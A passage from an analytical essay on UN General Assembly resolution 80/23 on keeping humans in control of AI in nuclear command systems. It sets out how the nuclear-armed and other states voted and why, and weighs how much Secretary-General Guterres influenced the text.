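| United States, United Kingdom, France | Against | The text does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI |
| Russia | Against | Premature; a matter mainly for nuclear-armed states; no agreed definitions |
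| Israel | Against | Did not address the text in its committee statements of 30 October and 3 November |
| North Korea | Against | Did not address the text in its committee statement of 30 October |
| China | Abstained | Similar to those of the other nuclear-weapon States, according to RSIS |
| India | Abstained | Too complex for now; AI may improve NC3; a technology should not be stigmatised |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Leaves out risks beyond NC3 and differences between states, according to RSIS |

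The resolution received 118 votes in favour, from about 61 per cent of the UN's members. Finnemore and Sikkink put the usual tipping point for a new norm at a third of all states, and support for the resolution was far above that. But none of the nuclear-armed states, whose conduct the norm would govern, voted for it.

The First Committee approved a broader resolution on military AI in the same session by 166 votes to five, with five abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Fifty-one more states supported that resolution than the nuclear one, mostly because some governments abstained when the subject was nuclear command. The United States opposed both resolutions, although it had supported the broader one when states introduced it in 2024. Its vote on 80/23 may therefore partly reflect a general turn against UN rules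 on AI.

### The reasons of the states that voted against

France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), also delivered for the United Kingdom and the United States, covers the resolution in three sentences. The three countries said they could not support it because it did not sufficiently address the potential benefits of AI. They repeated their "long-standing commitment" to human control and involvement in all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use. Minutes after voting against a resolution on this subject, the Trump administration thus restated a promise made under Biden.

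Their complaint has some basis. The resolution has a paragraph on the opportunities of AI, but the benefits it lists are for verifying disarmament and making it more transparent and accountable. The resolution does not mention that AI might recognise a false alarm or give a president more time, which are the uses that would interest a state running a nuclear force.

But the complaint does not explain why the three voted against instead of abstaining. Australia and Japan, both American allies, made the same criticism, yet Australia voted in favour and Japan abstained. The three states were probably more troubled by the demand for control of the whole network and the request for published policies. RSIS suggests that nuclear-weapon States also wanted to guard against even a non-binding resolution because it can create expectations about how they should behave. The three governments did not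 say this, but it fits the rest of their statement, in which they also rejected any idea that the prohibition treaty is becoming law for countries outside it.

In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, Russia's representative called it counterproductive to separate AI in nuclear forces from the wider question of strategic stability. He said nuclear-armed states should be the main participants in any such discussion because the issues were so sensitive. He also called the draft premature because states had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant, so any commitment would be open to very different interpretations. He asked other delegations to join Russia in voting against it.

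The opponents' strongest point is the one about definitions. Guterres has never defined a human decision, and the resolution does not define human control. But the third operative paragraph asks states to develop a common understanding, so a government that only wanted clearer terms could have supported that paragraph or abstained, as India did. Russia's main disagreement was about who should write the definitions. It took a similar view of the Pact for the Future. According to UN Transcripts, it told the committee on 6 November that it did not associate itself with that document.

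The Israeli and North Korean votes are harder to interpret. Israel spoke twice about other nuclear resolutions and North Korea spoke once, but neither mentioned this one. Both have broader reasons to distrust Assembly texts on nuclear weapons. North Korea told the committee that its nuclear status was fixed in its constitution and "irreversible forever".

### The three abstentions

India accepted the main point of the Secretary-General's call more clearly than that of the resolution, which it did not vote for. Its representative acknowledged that AI in NC3 "raises questions" and affirmed that humans would make the decisions, but argued that states did not yet share an understanding of the concepts. He added that AI could improve NC3.

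According to RSIS, Pakistan thought the resolution too narrow because AI can create nuclear dangers outside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). This is a reasonable objection from a country that had faced Indian missiles with AI-based guidance that May. Pakistan also objected that the text overlooked differences in how states run their systems and how much they disclose.

China had more reason than most states to vote yes, because the Assembly's text quoted its joint statement with the United States. RSIS reports that China's reasoning resembled that of the other nuclear-weapon States, but China did not vote against the text. The quotation may have helped Mexico avoid a Chinese vote against, although the United States still voted no.

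Several states without nuclear weapons thought Mexico had already conceded a lot. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition on disarmament, and that the nuclear-weapon States had still chosen to "turn their back". Switzerland praised Mexico for narrowing the draft to win support, but complained that the resolution did not address how human control of nuclear weapons differs from human control of other weapons, and that the proposed follow-up was vague. Mexico's concessions evidently helped with governments in the middle but did not win over any nuclear-armed state.

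### Whether the sponsors drew on Guterres

The resolution does not mention the Secretary-General. It cites none of his speeches, nor the policy brief, nor his June 2025 report on military AI, which included the call. It takes note of the December 2024 resolution that requested the report, but only as background on military AI. The Assembly looks to states for authority instead, citing the 1978 final document on disarmament, the Biden–Xi statement and the policy of France and the United Kingdom.

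That choice makes sense for a sponsor looking for votes, because a nuclear-armed state can dismiss a UN official's statement as his opinion more easily than it can dismiss its own. The lack of a citation is weaker evidence against Guterres's influence than it first appears, since Mexico could have taken the idea from him and then looked for sources that would embarrass a government voting against it.

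Mexico did not mention the Secretary-General when it introduced the draft either. Its representative said states had often expressed the concern in disarmament forums. The representative thanked the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, and individual members that had raised it. None of the governments that spoke about the resolution on 30 October and 3 November credited the Secretary-General.

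The timing better supports the view that Guterres influenced the resolution. Mexico said it had begun consultations on the draft in July 2025, one month after he published his report. The resolution also includes the limit he had used with the Arms Control Association and repeated in the Security Council that September, with the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" in three of its four operative paragraphs. But diplomats have used this phrase for decades, and sponsors who belong to the prohibition treaty would have insisted on it anyway. The resolution opens by stating that elimination is the only absolute guarantee against nuclear use, a statement negotiators had cut from the Pact a year earlier.

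The clearest trace of the call comes from Australia. In explaining its vote in favour, Australia repeated what its foreign minister had said in the Security Council's recent debate on AI, that human judgement and conscience should constrain any decision to use nuclear weapons. Guterres had opened that debate with the call, but Australia cited its minister rather than him.

Some supporters without nuclear weapons have come closer to Guterres's wording than any nuclear-armed state has. Iran said that states must never delegate control of nuclear decisions to autonomous systems. Zimbabwe told the committee that computer systems and AI should never be in a position to decide on launching nuclear weapons. Zimbabwe (2025) also stated that its vote was not a "license" for any use of nuclear weapons. Guterres's time limit guards against the same misunderstanding.

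### Two readings of his influence

One reading is that Guterres repeats what some nuclear-armed states had already accepted. The dates support this for the United States, the United Kingdom and France, and India's doctrine is older still. Two years before his first known statement on the subject, an American commission had recommended that the United States promise to keep launch decisions in human hands and urge other states to do the same. On this reading, the call is popular because it requires so little of states, and the nine states' policies would be the same today without it.

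The reading fits the early commitments well but the later ones less well. China and Russia both moved after July 2023. American pressure explains China's move better than Guterres's call does, but nobody outside the two governments knows what persuaded them. The reading also leaves out the General Assembly, where the Western states voted against a text that took note of their own positions, because they wanted to keep control over what the principle means. If the principle were as settled as they suggest, they should have found it easy to agree on a text.

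The other reading is that Guterres helps states without nuclear weapons keep pressing the demand and make it visible when nuclear-armed states refuse. More states without nuclear weapons are certainly making the demand. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor*, a newsletter by disarmament campaigners who follow the committee, reported in autumn 2025 that more delegations than ever were worried about AI in NC3. For instance, Mozambique warned that most existing safeguards predate "the age of algorithmic warfare". The vote that followed put all nine nuclear-armed states on record and led India and the three Western states to explain their policies publicly.

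The demand has also continued since the resolution. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto spoke about the risks of AI in nuclear weapons systems at an ICAN forum in New York on 29 November 2026. Five days later the 75 parties to the prohibition treaty called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of their weapons. Another 26 signatories and 46 observers attended their meeting, according to WGAU. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. Guterres had warned the Security Council about AI in NC3 ten days earlier, but the treaty parties had already raised the effects of new technology on nuclear weapons as a group in December 2023.

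Exposing a state's refusal puts only limited pressure on it. Anyone can now show that the United States voted against resolution 80/23, but an American official can answer that the country supports human control and disliked the text, which is at least partly true. Critics would have a stronger case if they asked why none of the four states that the Assembly quoted has explained how it puts human control into practice. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, similarly describes the resolution as a cautious step, limited by rivalry and by states' uneven commitments.

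The two readings describe different groups of states, so both can be partly right. Guterres mostly repeated an existing policy when he addressed Washington, London and Paris. For the non-nuclear states, he was one useful advocate among several. He had regular access to the Security Council and a report that put the subject before every government. Mexico deserves most of the credit for resolution 80/23 because it wrote a text and collected the votes. Guterres probably made a small contribution, and the public record does not show that the resolution depended on it.

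### Evidence that would settle the question

Mexico's early drafts would be the most useful documents. If the July 2025 version cited Guterres's report and negotiators later removed the citation to win votes, the case for his influence would be much stronger. If the work began before June 2025, or started from a paper by the prohibition treaty's members, he would look more like a supporter of the idea than its source. The notes that American and Chinese officials prepared for the Lima meeting could show whether either side used the call as an argument.

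A sponsor could separate objections to the principle from objections to its scope by asking the Assembly to agree only that humans, not machines, must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. At least five nuclear-armed states have already said nearly this. If China and India voted in favour, the breadth of 80/23 had probably kept them from supporting it. If the nuclear-armed states still refused, their objection would be to letting the Assembly set any rule for their forces. Even a unanimous vote would not show that Guterres had caused it, although governments might credit him when explaining their votes.

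A step that required a sacrifice would matter more than either. A nuclear-armed state could publish how its officers check an AI-assisted warning, or withdraw software that ranks strike options, and cite the UN demand as a reason. An announcement by Israel or North Korea would also matter a lot, since each would have to give up an advantage to make it.

Guterres's departure on 31 December 2026 will be a rough test of the second reading. If his successor drops the call and non-nuclear states keep tabling resolutions and winning similar majorities, they did not need a Secretary-General to sustain the demand. If their efforts fade, that would suggest his support mattered, unless Mexico's government lost interest at the same time.
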